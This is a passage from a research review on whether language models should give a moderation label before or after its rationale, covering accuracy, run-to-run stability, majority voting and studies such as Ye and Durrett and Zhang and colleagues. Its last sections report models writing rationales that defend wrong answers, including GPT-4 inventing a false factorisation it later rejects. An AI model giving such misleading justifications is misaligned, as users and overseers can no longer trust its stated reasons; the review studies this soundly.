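Some recent experiments have found much larger differences between the orders, but the quality of the reasoning does not always seem to be the cause. *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* kept the instructions and JSON format the same and changed only the order of the answer and the rationale. It used two fairly small models that read images, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5, each with about 7 billion parameters.

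In one task, the models had to say whether a picture supported a sentence, contradicted it, or did neither. The scores are F1, which combines how many of the true cases of a label a model finds with how often it is right when it gives that label. On contradictions, Qwen scored 79.2 with reasons first and 52.1 with the answer first, while LLaVA scored 62.4 with reasons first and 75.6 with the answer first. The test had 5,720 contradictions, so these gaps are not due to a small sample. Qwen gave the same answer in both orders for only 58 per cent of the contradictions. Where the picture supported the sentence, Qwen's scores were almost equal, at 81.3 with reasons first and 81.7 with the answer first.

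A second task shows how such a gap can arise. Qwen saw two pictures and had to choose the one that matched a caption. When the first picture was correct, Qwen chose it 71.5 per cent of the time with reasons first and 42.5 per cent with the answer first. When the second picture was correct, Qwen chose it 55.5 per cent of the time with reasons first and 82.5 per cent with the answer first. The order changed which picture Qwen tended to choose but hardly changed its average accuracy, which was 63.5 per cent with reasons first and 62.5 per cent with the answer first.

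The same thing could mislead a moderation team. If one order makes a model more likely to answer "remove", that order will look more accurate on a test set full of comments that break the rules and less accurate on a set of harmless ones. The team should count wrongly removed and wrongly kept comments separately, and test on a mix of comments similar to what the forum receives.

Some apparent mistakes are only failures to answer in the required form. With reasons first, Qwen more often wrote that none of the options was right, or wrote out a caption instead of giving its number. Software that expects one of a fixed set of labels counts these replies as wrong. *Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?* (2026) compared direct answers with chain of thought and found effects of this kind in both directions. On CaseHOLD, a multiple-choice test about case law, seven of nine models did 9 to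 37 points worse when they reasoned first, likely because they lost track of the answer format while reasoning. Claude 3.5 Haiku gained 19 points. On ContractNLI, a test about contracts, a Nemotron model gained 44 points because the scoring software often couldn't read its direct answers.

Developers can fix that problem without changing the order, for example by enforcing a list of allowed labels. Until they do, a comparison of the two orders partly measures how well the model follows formatting instructions.

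### Asking for less

The amount of explanation a prompt requires can also affect the label's accuracy. In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (2026), four models that read images classified pictures with an average accuracy of 93.8 per cent when they gave only a label. Accuracy fell steadily as the prompts required richer explanations, reaching 90.1 per cent when the models had to explain their labels in formal logic. Huang and colleagues found a similar drop when they asked ChatGPT for word scores.

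For simple scoring tasks, putting the label first can improve accuracy and use fewer tokens. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) used OLMo 2 32B to score hundreds of thousands of short texts from 0 to 2. It adapted an earlier prompt that asked for an explanation and then a score. With the score first, the model agreed more closely with human annotators, and because only the scores were needed, each judgement took about 10 tokens instead of 150.

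## Does the order matter when a model is trained on explanations?

The order matters, at least for small models. A model trained on examples that contain both a label and a rationale usually labels new cases more accurately if the label comes first. But training on labels alone often works as well, and sometimes better.

When a prompted model writes its rationale after the label, the rationale can't improve that label. Training, however, changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it processes text. Learning to explain why a comment breaks a rule can change the weights in ways that also help the model label later comments, even if it gives only the label.

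### What each order trains a model to do

Suppose a forum trains a classifier on its moderators' past decisions. For the parking comment, the model might learn to produce one of these two texts:

- Label first: "Remove. The comment calls the driver an idiot."
- Reasons first: "The comment calls the driver an idiot. Remove."

The model predicts each token from the comment and the correct tokens before it. Training reduces the loss, a number that is larger when the model gives the correct tokens a lower probability. If x is the comment, y the label, e the rationale and e_t its token number t, the loss is:

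- label first: −log P(y | x) − Σ log P(e_t | x, y, e_<t)
- reasons first: −Σ log P(e_t | x, e_<t) − log P(y | x, e)

With the label first, the first term trains the model to go straight from the comment to the label, as it must in use. With reasons first, the last term trains it to find the label when it already has a correct rationale, which can be much easier. Camburu and colleagues trained a network to predict the label from a human explanation alone, without the two sentences being explained, and the network was right 96.83 per cent of the time. In use, however, a reasons-first model has to rely on its own rationale, which may be wrong.

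### Early models trained on explanations

Camburu and colleagues' PredictAndExplain model turned each pair of sentences into a list of numbers, which it passed to a classifier and to a second network that wrote the explanation. The second network started from the correct label during training and from the classifier's label in use. The model labelled 83.96 per cent of the test pairs correctly, compared with 84.01 per cent for the same design without explanations, so learning to explain made almost no difference to accuracy.

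ExplainThenPredict, which predicted the label from its own explanation, scored 81.59 per cent. A version with attention, which lets a network give more weight to particular words as it generates text, scored 81.71 per cent.

Camburu and colleagues also checked the first 100 explanations from each model by hand. They judged 49.8 per cent of ExplainThenPredict's explanations correct, or 64.27 per cent with attention. For PredictAndExplain they judged 34.68 per cent correct, but they counted only the 80 cases where the model predicted the correct label. Over all 100 cases the figure would be about 28 per cent. The order may not have caused the gap between the two models, because they chose PredictAndExplain's settings for accurate labels and ExplainThenPredict's for good explanations.

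Wiegreffe and colleagues repeated the comparison with T5, a newer language model from Google. In their pipeline, one T5 model wrote the reasons and another chose the label from the reasons alone. Their joint model was a single T5 that wrote the label and then the reasons. The joint model was slightly more accurate than the pipeline on Camburu and colleagues' sentence pairs (90.81 per cent against 89.11), and much more accurate on commonsense questions with three possible answers (64.84 against 53.47) and with five (55.61 against 45.45).

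The pipeline's second model never saw the question, which was a handicap separate from the order. For example, one question asks what people eating a hamburger with friends are trying to do, and the human explanation is that a hamburger with friends usually indicates a good time. That explanation is harder to match to an answer without the question. Even with human explanations, letting the second model see the question raised its accuracy on the five-answer questions from 68.63 to 80.84 per cent.

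Jang and Lukasiewicz (2021), in *Are Training Resources Insufficient?*, removed that handicap by giving the second model both the question and the explanation. Explaining first still scored lower on the five-answer questions, at 46.93 per cent against 57.74 per cent for deciding first. The main cause seems to be that the second model was trained on human explanations but tested on machine-written ones. Training it on machine-written explanations instead raised its accuracy to 55.94 per cent.

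Their decide-then-explain system used a separate model for the labels, which was never given an explanation. Its accuracy on the sentence pairs was therefore the same whether 10 per cent of the training examples had explanations or all of them did. This is useful for a forum with thousands of past decisions but few written reasons. It also means the experiment cannot show whether explanations improve labels.

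### Scrambled reasons

Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, compared the two orders in distillation, where a small model learns from text that a larger one has written. The larger model, Mistral 7B, wrote a rationale for the correct answer to each training question. They trained each of three small models in three ways: on the answers alone, on the rationale followed by the answer, and on the answer followed by the rationale. They repeated the last two with the words of each rationale shuffled.

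The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three sets of multiple-choice questions about commonsense and elementary science.

| Model | Answers alone | Reasons first | Answer first | Scrambled reasons first | Answer first, scrambled reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 70.1 |
| Phi-1.5 | 67.1 | 71.4 | 75.5 | 34.5 | 74.2 |
| Gemma 2B | 66.7 | 70.5 | 73.2 | 27.2 | 71.6 |

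Every model did better on every set of questions when it was trained to give the answer before the reasons rather than after them. Some of the differences were tiny, such as about three questions out of 500 for GPT-2 on the science set.

Scrambling the words of the rationale hardly mattered when it came after the answer. The scrambled text contained no argument, so the models cannot have gained much from learning to follow one step by step. They seem to have learned which ideas connect a question to its answer. For example, one question is whether a nerd or a bodybuilder can probably pitch a baseball faster, and its rationale mentions strength and throwing. A model that learns to expect those words after the question links bodybuilders to fast pitching, whatever order the words come in.

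Two further tests support this explanation. Wadhwa and colleagues kept only the 15 most influential tokens of each rationale, out of about 36, and the models did roughly as well as with the full text. When the researchers instead used 15 words similar in meaning to the answer, the models did about as well as with answers alone. To help, the added words have to connect the question to the answer, not just resemble the answer.

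When the scrambled reasons came first, the models had to write a jumble of words and then answer based on it. Gemma 2B got 20.5 per cent right on two-option questions, where guessing would get about 50 per cent, so many of its replies probably contained no usable answer.

Mistral was given the correct answers when it wrote the rationales, and one that Wadhwa and colleagues print begins "The answer is B because". A model trained to write such a rationale before its answer still decides before it explains, so the comparison may underestimate how much good step-by-step reasoning could help.

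### Reasons for safety labels

In an experiment closer to moderation, described in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained a 400-million-parameter model to label prompts to a chatbot as safe or unsafe. Some versions learned only the label, while others learned the label followed by a one-sentence reason written by a larger model. They did not test putting the reason before the label.

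Adding a reason after the label raised accuracy when the model was trained with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Balanced accuracy, the average of the scores on safe and unsafe prompts, rose from 78.7 to 82.7 per cent. When all the weights were trained, it rose from 81.3 to 82.6 per cent, which could be chance.

They then replaced the reasons in the LoRA version to find out what had helped. The last column shows how often the model flagged harmless prompts that only look harmful.

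| Text after the label in training | Balanced accuracy | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.7 | 66.0 |
| The same sentence every time | 78.2 | 58.1 |
| A reason for a different prompt | 80.3 | 44.3 |
| A reason for a different prompt with the same label | 81.1 | 40.7 |
| The reason for this prompt | 82.7 | 29.1 |

Training on the fixed sentence did not improve accuracy, so a longer training text alone did not help. The right reason helped most, which fits Wadhwa and colleagues' finding that the particular words matter. It is less clear why a reason for an unrelated prompt helped at all. Alderete and colleagues point out that the model soon memorised the fixed sentence and had nothing more to learn from it, while the varied reasons kept producing a loss throughout training.

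The true gain may be smaller than four points. When Alderete and colleagues halved the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, the label-only version improved by 1.67 points. They did not test the lower rate on the version trained with reasons. If that version would not have improved too, the gain falls to about 2.3 points.

### When labels alone work better

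In other experiments, adding rationales to the training data made labels worse, whether the rationale came before or after the label. Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, trained Qwen1.5 models of several sizes on Chinese tasks such as identifying the topic of a text or the writer's stance. The table gives the average score on five kinds of task.

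| Parameters | Labels alone | Reasons first | Label first | Separate losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 73.4 | 61.3 | 68.1 | 77.0 |
| 7 billion | 88.5 | 80.0 | 84.4 | 88.8 |
| 32 billion | 91.4 | 87.0 | 89.9 | 91.8 |

Models trained to give the label first beat models trained to give reasons first at every size, but models trained on labels alone beat both. The gap between the two orders shrank from almost 7 points for the smallest model to less than 3 for the largest, so it may be even smaller in today's much larger models.

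Shi and colleagues blame the length of the rationales. Training normally averages the loss over all tokens, so if a rationale has 99 tokens and the label has one, the label gets only a hundredth of the weight. The 7-billion-parameter model's results fit this explanation. Adding rationales after the label lowered its score by 12 points on the task with the longest rationales and by 0.4 to 3.3 points on the other four.

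The last column of the table shows the paper's solution, which trains the model to write the label and the rationale as two separate replies to the same input, with equal weight on the two losses. This was the only method that consistently beat training on labels alone. It uses neither order, since the label and the rationale never appear in the same reply.

The quality of the explanations may matter too. On five-answer commonsense questions, Wiegreffe and colleagues' joint model scored 6 points lower than a model trained on answers alone, while Wadhwa and colleagues' models gained 4 to 8 points. Wiegreffe and colleagues used short human explanations, some of them poor, while Wadhwa and colleagues used explanations generated by Mistral. The models also differed, so this comparison is only suggestive.

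In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 2 7B on 18 datasets, either to give reasons before the label or to give the label alone. Giving reasons first raised accuracy by more than 40 points on all four arithmetic datasets, but lowered it on 11 of the 18, mostly tasks such as judging sentiment or topic. In prompting, too, reasons help mainly with problems that take several steps.

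When Zhu and colleagues replaced the rationales with meaningless filler of the same length, the harm disappeared, so it came from the content of the rationales. They also examined 100 cases that only the model trained on labels had classified correctly. In 75 of them the rationale was illogical or irrelevant, and in another 23 it just restated the problem. For example, when asked what kind of answer the question "What position did Willie Davis play in baseball?" calls for, the model wrote that the question was about a position and chose "entity", but the correct label was "human beings".

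Putting the reasons first did have one advantage, bringing the model's confidence closer to its actual accuracy on 12 of the 18 datasets. Zhu and colleagues measured confidence by running each case ten times and counting how often the most common answer appeared, which takes a lot of compute when a classifier handles many cases.

Newer studies of other kinds of data also found that models did better with the label first or with no rationale. *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026) trained models to estimate patients' risk of dementia. Its main measure was the chance that a model ranks a patient with the disease above one without it. Models trained on labels alone averaged 0.73, compared with about 0.60 for models that wrote a rationale first. *Efficient Reasoning Distillation* (2026) trained a small model to answer questions about videos, and found that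 rationales lowered accuracy when placed before the answer but raised it when placed after.

Training can also remove much of the difference between the orders. *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* trained its image-reading models on both orders, with the same rationales in each. Before training, Qwen scored 27 points higher on contradictions when it gave reasons first. After training, it scored 88.4 on them with the answer first and 87.4 with reasons first. It also gave the same answer in both orders for 93.5 per cent of the contradictions, up from 58.1 per cent.

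### Rationales written for a known label

Most of these training sets contain rationales from a larger model that was given the correct label. Shi and colleagues compared the rationales their larger model wrote with and without a label. Without one, its rationales were brief, usually made a single point, and sometimes supported the wrong answer. With the correct label, they were fuller and more coherent. With a wrong label, they were long and muddled, and misinterpreted the text to fit the label. So when a moderator mislabels a training example, the rationale can be bad too. Shi and colleagues cleaned up the labels before generating any rationales.

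Showing the larger model the answer can hurt training when the rationale is supposed to work out the answer. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that it lowered the score on a test of mathematics problems by 16.2 points. Most of the drop came from rationales that stated the answer early instead of deriving it. This could have put the reasons-first order at a disadvantage in Wadhwa and colleagues' experiment, but it cannot explain Zhu and colleagues' results, because their larger model wrote its rationales without seeing the answer, and they kept only those that reached the right one.

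### Stopping after the label

If a model is trained to write the label first, the operator can stop it after the label, as with a label-first prompt. The operator then needs rationales only for training, not for every post. In Alderete and colleagues' experiment, the rationales averaged 34 tokens, so stopping early would remove nearly all of the output. If a user appeals, the operator can let the model continue and write its rationale.

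This saving is not possible with a model trained to write reasons first, because it has learned to produce a label only after the reasons. Shi and colleagues did not test such models on direct answers, since the models may not give them.

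## Which order gives steadier labels, scores and reasons?

Putting the label first probably makes the label steadier, but the evidence is thin and mostly indirect. Researchers have tested stability much less than accuracy or faithfulness. Some experiments run one prompt many times and others swap the order of label and explanation once, but hardly any do both.

### What to measure

Suppose a forum asks the model to classify the parking comment four times in each order and to quote the words it based each label on. The results below are invented.

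| Run | Reasons first | Label first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remove: "Only an idiot" | Keep: "Read the sign next time" |
| 2 | Remove: "Only an idiot", "Read the sign next time" | Keep: "would park there" |
| 3 | Remove: "Only an idiot" | Keep: "would park there", "Read the sign next time" |
| 4 | Keep: "would park there" | Keep: "Read the sign next time" |

Pairwise agreement measures whether the label repeats:

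label agreement = pairs of runs with the same label / all pairs of runs

Four runs can be compared in six pairs. The labels match in three of those pairs when the model gives its reasons first, an agreement of 0.5, and in all six when it gives the label first, an agreement of 1.

For the reasons, a common measure is Jaccard overlap, the number of shared items divided by the number of different items in either list. If A and B are the quotations from two runs:

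J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

It makes sense to average the overlap in reasons only over runs with the same label, since the reasons should change when the label does. With reasons first, the three pairs of "remove" runs have overlaps of 1/2, 1 and 1/2, an average of 0.67. The six label-first pairs average 0.42. In this example, the label-first prompt gives a steadier label but less steady reasons.

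To see whether the order itself changes the label, compare each reasons-first run with each label-first run. Twelve of the 16 pairs disagree, or 0.75. But a model that changes its label from run to run would produce some disagreement even if the order had no effect. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, deals with this problem by subtracting the disagreement between reruns:

effect of the swap = disagreement between orders − average disagreement within each order

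Here that is 0.75 − (0.5 + 0) / 2 = 0.5. A real test would average over many comments.

Subtracting the disagreement between same-order reruns can make a large difference. In the earlier example of the affectionate slur, the model wrote "remove" with probability 0.44 in one order and 0.55 in the other. Two runs in different orders would disagree 50.6 per cent of the time, but two runs in the same order would disagree 49.4 per cent of the time on average, so changing the order adds only 1.2 percentage points.

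Jaccard overlap works better for quotations than for free text, because "insults the driver" and "a personal attack" can express the same reason but share no words. A researcher could instead list the factors that each rationale mentions and compare the lists. *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* defines a scale for this kind of comparison, on which an overlap of 34 to 66 per cent counts as "moderately reproducible", but leaves the measurement to future work.

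### The expected trade

When the model gives the label first, chance variation in the rationale can't affect the label. The label may constrain the reasons that follow, but they can still differ from run to run.

How much this protects the label depends on the temperature, which controls how often the model picks a token other than the most likely one. If the model samples freely and writes "remove" with probability p, two runs agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², whichever order it uses. For the slur example, the probability of agreement is 0.507 with reasons first and 0.505 with the label first, so putting the label first doesn't make the label steadier here.

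Even at temperature zero (greedy decoding), both orders can give different outputs when rerun. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) lists several likely causes in cloud services, including tiny rounding differences that arise when a server processes many requests together. These differences change the output only when two tokens are almost equally likely, which is more likely to happen somewhere in a long rationale than in a one-word label. If each token had a 1-in-1,000 chance of changing on a rerun, a one-token label would change 0.1 per cent of the time and a 300-token rationale 26 per cent of the time. Most of the changed rationales would probably still lead to the same label, but some would not.

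### Running the same prompt again

Yorke ran the closest recent test of this trade-off. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, judged which of two models had better answered each of 500 coding and mathematics prompts. The answers stayed the same throughout. GPT-4.1 judged each pair twice, swapping the order of the answers, and Yorke combined the two verdicts into a win, a loss or a tie. Some setups asked for reasoning before the verdict, and others asked for the verdict alone. Yorke reran each setup unchanged at temperature zero.

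The table gives the percentage of outcomes that changed on a rerun and the percentage that were ties. The "description" is a sentence telling the judge that the prompt is a coding task.

| Instructions | Changed, reasons first | Changed, label only | Ties, reasons first | Ties, label only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard criteria | 21.2 | 5.6 | 18.5 | 43.5 |
| Standard criteria and description | 17.7 | 7.0 | 18.2 | 41.0 |
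| Accuracy criteria | 19.3 | 2.0 | 21.1 | 52.7 |
| Accuracy criteria and description | 19.3 | 3.4 | 19.3 | 50.6 |

In every row, outcomes were much steadier without reasoning. With the standard criteria, the judge also had to write its own answer in the reasons-first condition before comparing the other two, which could have added variation. But the two prompts with accuracy criteria differ in little besides the request for analysis, and the gap in steadiness between them is even larger.

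Some of the steadiness came from calling more ties, which doesn't necessarily make a judge better. A judge that always called a tie would never change its verdict, but it would be useless. Yorke had no correct answers to check the verdicts against, so the extra ties could reflect either sensible caution or a failure to notice differences. The two models were also closely matched, so many verdicts were close. When the standard reasons-first judge had no preference in one run, 43 per cent of outcomes changed between two other runs, compared with about 5 per cent when it had a strong preference.

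This only approximates a test of decide-then-explain, because the label-only prompts never asked for reasons afterwards, and asking for them can affect the label. The result does support the idea that variation in the written reasoning causes variation in the label.

A moderation team could easily miss this kind of instability. Across three runs of the standard reasons-first setup, the overall scores were close (52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100) because changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. The share of comments a forum removes could look just as steady even though many users would get a different decision on a second try.

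The choice of model may matter as much as the order. Ayyagari ran four judges ten times each at temperature zero. On one benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13 per cent of its verdicts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5 and 10 per cent.

Explaining before the verdict may still make a judge more coherent. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) had models score answers one at a time and also compare them in pairs, then checked whether the answer with the higher score won the comparison. Without an explanation before the verdict, most judges became less coherent on easy cases. On hard cases, weaker models often got much worse, while a few of the strongest, such as DeepSeek-V3, held steady or improved slightly. A judge that explains first could therefore vary more from run to run but apply its standards more coherently across scoring and comparison.

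### A shifted average

An older experiment, in *LLM as a Scorer* (Chen, Chu and Nakayama, 2024), did repeat both orders. Four OpenAI models each scored 25 sets of machine-written dialogues from 1 (no problems) to 10 (severe problems), ten times per set with each prompt. The table gives the mean score and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread around the mean.

| Model | Score first | Reasons first |
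|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | 4.66 ± 1.15 | 5.78 ± 1.42 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2023 | 5.49 ± 1.22 | 7.66 ± 0.81 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 3.26 ± 1.11 | 5.34 ± 1.22 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 7.69 ± 1.06 | 7.54 ± 0.95 |

The second row comes from a prompt that showed a sample reply, and the others from one that described the format.

Giving reasons first raised the June GPT-4's average by about two points but hardly changed its spread. The spread grew for two of the four models and shrank for the other two, so neither order was reliably steadier.

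Suppose a site sends every dialogue that scores above 5 to a human. With the June GPT-4, it would send far more dialogues if the model gave its reasons before the score. The site could correct for the higher average by raising its threshold, but that wouldn't stabilize a score that is 4 on one run and 6 on the next.

The standard deviations may also combine the judge's run-to-run variation with real differences in quality between dialogues. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) separates the two. Two small OpenAI models scored answers to 29 questions 50 times, and 44.7 per cent of the variance in the scores came from run-to-run variation. The same calculation for each order would test steadiness much better than the combined figures do.

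Chen and colleagues suspect that scores rose because the model could take its own list of problems into account. One of the special rules in their prompt was to give the number of problems more weight than their impact. When they removed the rules and tested one set of dialogues 50 times, most scores fell and the differences between prompts shrank. They did not compare the scores with human ones, so it is unclear whether the higher scores are more accurate.

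### Swapping the order once

In *Order Matters in Hallucination*, Xie (2024) had four models answer multiple-choice questions in both orders and counted how often the two answers matched. Agreement ranged from 65.8 per cent for Gemini 1.5 Flash on logic questions to 90.2 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a test of humorous changes to film and band names.

Most of these differences don't show up in the accuracy figures. Gemini changed its answer to 342 of the 1,000 logic questions when the order was swapped, but its accuracy was 60.4 per cent with the answer first and 62.2 per cent with the reasons first. On the humour test, Claude changed about one answer in ten, but its accuracy was 88.8 per cent in both orders. Some of this disagreement would have appeared without any swap, but Xie gives no figures for reruns of the same prompt, so we can't tell how much.

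In one of Xie's examples, reasoning first changed Claude's answer. The question was when to watch out for vampires. Claude correctly replied that vampires aren't real when it had to answer first, but chose "at night" after working through the folklore.

Disagreement between the orders can also be a useful sign that a label may be wrong. On the humour questions where Claude's two answers differed, the better order was right only 39 per cent of the time. A forum could run both orders on a sample of comments and send those with conflicting labels to a moderator.

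The nearest test for quoted evidence is in *Lost in Interpretation* (2026), where Banerjee, Jha and colleagues asked small models to label texts in Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali, quote evidence from the text, and explain the label in English. They then swapped the order of the quotations and the explanation. The label came first both times, so the test does not compare explain-then-decide with decide-then-explain.

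The quotations changed little between orders. An appendix gives a mean Jaccard overlap of 0.87, which is like sharing 13 words out of 15, but the main text gives 0.78 for the same check. Banerjee and colleagues found no significant change in how well the quotations matched human ones, or in how often hiding the quoted words changed the label. They attributed the remaining variation to random sampling, which they could have tested by rerunning the prompt in a single order. The result suggests that once a model has written the label, it quotes much the same words whether the quotations or the explanation come next.

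### Taking a vote

An operator who wants the reasons first can steady the label by running the model several times and keeping the most common label. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, call this self-consistency. If a_i is the label from run i, and there are m runs, the chosen label is the a that maximises

Σ 1(a_i = a), for i = 1 to m

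where 1(…) counts 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. Each run has its own rationale, so the result depends less on any one of them. Suppose a comment gets the label "remove" in 70 per cent of single runs:

| Runs per vote | Chance that the vote is "remove" | Chance that two votes agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| 15 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Voting helps less with close cases. In the slur example, where reasons-first runs returned "keep" 56 per cent of the time, a majority vote of 15 runs would still be "remove" about a third of the time.

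Wang and colleagues took 40 samples per question. Voting among them raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM on school mathematics problems from 56.5 to 74.4 per cent. When they repeated the procedure ten times, accuracy had a standard deviation of at most half a percentage point on any task, although individual answers could have changed more.

The cost rises in proportion to the number of runs. For the platform with a billion posts a month, writing reasons before every label cost about $25,000, so a vote of five runs would cost about $125,000. A label-first prompt avoids this cost if the operator can see token probabilities.

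The accuracy gains from voting have also shrunk. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) found that they levelled off early on newer models and sometimes reversed with many samples. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), going from one sample to eight appeared to help about three times as much without a chain of thought as with one, partly because the models made fewer mistakes when they reasoned, and partly because those mistakes were more alike. Reasoning first can therefore make answers more uniform on some problems.

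A steadier label can still be wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) points out that if a model's most likely answer is wrong, adding samples makes the vote more likely to be wrong. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found something similar in essay marking, where models gave very repeatable scores that were too high or too low, depending on the model.

Voting also doesn't make the reasons steadier. After a vote of ten to five for "remove", the operator has ten rationales for the winning label and must pick one to send to the user. Two users who posted the same comment could get the same decision with different explanations.

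## Does a label already written bend the reasons that follow?

Once a model has written a label, the reasons that follow usually support it, even when the label is wrong. Sometimes they include claims the model would reject if asked about them separately. Putting the reasons first reduces the problem but does not remove it, because the first reason a model writes can bias the later ones in the same way.

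### What the worry is

In decide-then-explain, the model draws the rationale e from P(e | x, y), so the label y is part of the text it continues. In training text, the sentences after a verdict mostly support it. A model that has just labeled a comment "remove" is therefore most likely to argue for removing it, and likewise for "keep".

It is easy to argue for either label on the parking comment, which moderators could read either way. If chance had produced the other label, the user would have received a reason for that label instead and might have found it just as convincing.

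A rationale should fit its label, of course. The trouble is that a model may be able to fit one to any label. Bayes' rule shows how much a reader can learn from the fit:

odds that the label is right, given a rationale that agrees with it = odds that the label is right × P(agrees | right label) / P(agrees | wrong label)

If a model's rationales support its wrong labels at the same rate as its right ones, the ratio of those rates is 1, and a supporting rationale should not change a reader's confidence that the label is correct.

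### An early test of both orders

Ye and Durrett compared the two orders on four models from before ChatGPT: Meta's OPT and OpenAI's GPT-3, InstructGPT and text-davinci-002. They used three tasks with 250 test items each. The first used the questions about invented people mentioned earlier, each with a short text of facts. The second used the questions that come with misleading paragraphs and require facts from two others. The third used Camburu and colleagues' sentence pairs. The prompts contained 6 to 32 solved examples with explanations, and the models used greedy decoding.

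The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the answer first (A) and the reasons first (R).

| Model | Invented people, A | Invented people, R | Misleading paragraphs, A | Misleading paragraphs, R | Sentence pairs, A | Sentence pairs, R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 40.2 | 29.6 | 43.3 | 52.6 | 43.4 | 39.3 |
| GPT-3 | 51.3 | 47.1 | 48.7 | 54.1 | 48.7 | 40.4 |
| InstructGPT | 53.6 | 58.5 | 51.5 | 58.2 | 59.4 | 41.8 |
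| text-davinci-002 | 81.1 | 86.9 | 77.2 | 82.4 | 69.4 | 75.6 |

Putting the reasons first worked better in seven of the twelve comparisons. It helped every model on the misleading paragraphs, but it lowered InstructGPT's score on the sentence pairs by almost 18 points. Only text-davinci-002 improved on all three tasks, and Ye and Durrett could not explain why, because OpenAI had not published how it differed from InstructGPT. Some scores varied by several points depending on which solved examples were in the prompt.

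The accuracy figures are now mainly of historical interest. The analysis of the rationales is more useful because it separates whether a rationale supports the answer from whether it is true to the text, which are easy to confuse. For the invented people, software could check both. The table gives the percentage of rationales that passed each check.

| Model | Agrees with answer, A | Agrees with answer, R | True to the text, A | True to the text, R |
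|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 81.2 | 47.2 | 64.0 | 77.2 |
| GPT-3 | 83.2 | 64.8 | 52.4 | 59.2 |
| InstructGPT | 95.2 | 64.8 | 51.6 | 72.8 |
| text-davinci-002 | 96.4 | 85.2 | 83.2 | 91.6 |

In all four models, rationales written after the answer agreed with it more often, but were true less often, than rationales written before it. One would expect this if an answer already in the text pulls the rationale towards it at the expense of the facts. That pull is not the only influence on agreement, though, since InstructGPT's reasons-first rationales did better on both agreement and truth when the text included misleading paragraphs.

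### Why agreement is poor evidence

Ye and Durrett also report how often each check's result matched whether the answer was correct. Those figures let readers calculate how InstructGPT's right and wrong answers about the invented people differed.

| | Answer first | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers with an agreeing rationale | 134 of 137 | 115 of 146 |
| Wrong answers with an agreeing rationale | 104 of 113 | 47 of 104 |
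| Right answers with a true rationale | 120 of 137 | about 122 of 146 |
| Wrong answers with a true rationale | 9 of 113 | about 60 of 104 |

When InstructGPT gave its answer first, its rationales supported 98 per cent of its right answers and 92 per cent of its wrong ones. The ratio of these rates is only 1.06, so by Bayes' rule an agreeing rationale raises the probability that the answer is right from 55 per cent to 56. When it gave its reasons first, the ratio was 1.74, and an agreeing rationale raises the probability from 58 per cent to 71.

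The sentence pairs show this even more clearly. When InstructGPT gave the label first, 98.8 per cent of its rationales agreed with the label, but only 62 per cent of the labels were right. At least 92 of the 95 wrong labels came with a rationale that supported them.

Checking the facts worked much better than checking agreement, and it worked best with the answer first. In that order, answers with true rationales were right 93 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent when the reasons came first. On this task, InstructGPT's rationales for wrong answers were rarely true. Ye and Durrett therefore went through the model's five most likely answers, rejecting each one with a false rationale until they reached one with a true rationale. This raised accuracy from 52.4 to 74.8 per cent.

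### Defending a wrong answer

These results do not prove that the written answer caused the false reasons. A model that misread the text could get both the answer and the reason wrong without either affecting the other. To rule this out, a researcher has to ask the model about the reason without the answer in its context.

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 500 yes-or-no questions in each of three subjects: prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. A model could defend a wrong answer only with a specific false claim, such as a factor that a prime number does not have. Both models began more than 95 per cent of their answers with "yes" or "no". ChatGPT was right on 39.9 per cent of the questions and GPT-4 on 16.6 per cent, and every wrong answer came with a justification.

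In one case, GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime and gave the factorisation 13 × 745, which equals 9685. In a new session, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677. When asked about their own false claims separately, ChatGPT recognised 67 per cent of them as false and GPT-4 87 per cent. Every claim in this check was false, so a habit of answering "no" would raise both figures. Even so, ignorance is not a good explanation for most of the false claims.

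Zhang and colleagues chose questions that a model cannot reliably answer in one step, so both models were bound to start with many wrong answers. Moderation also differs in that a wrong label rarely needs a false claim to support it. A model can defend "remove" or "keep" by choosing which true facts to mention, so an auditor who checked each fact against the comment would find no mistake.

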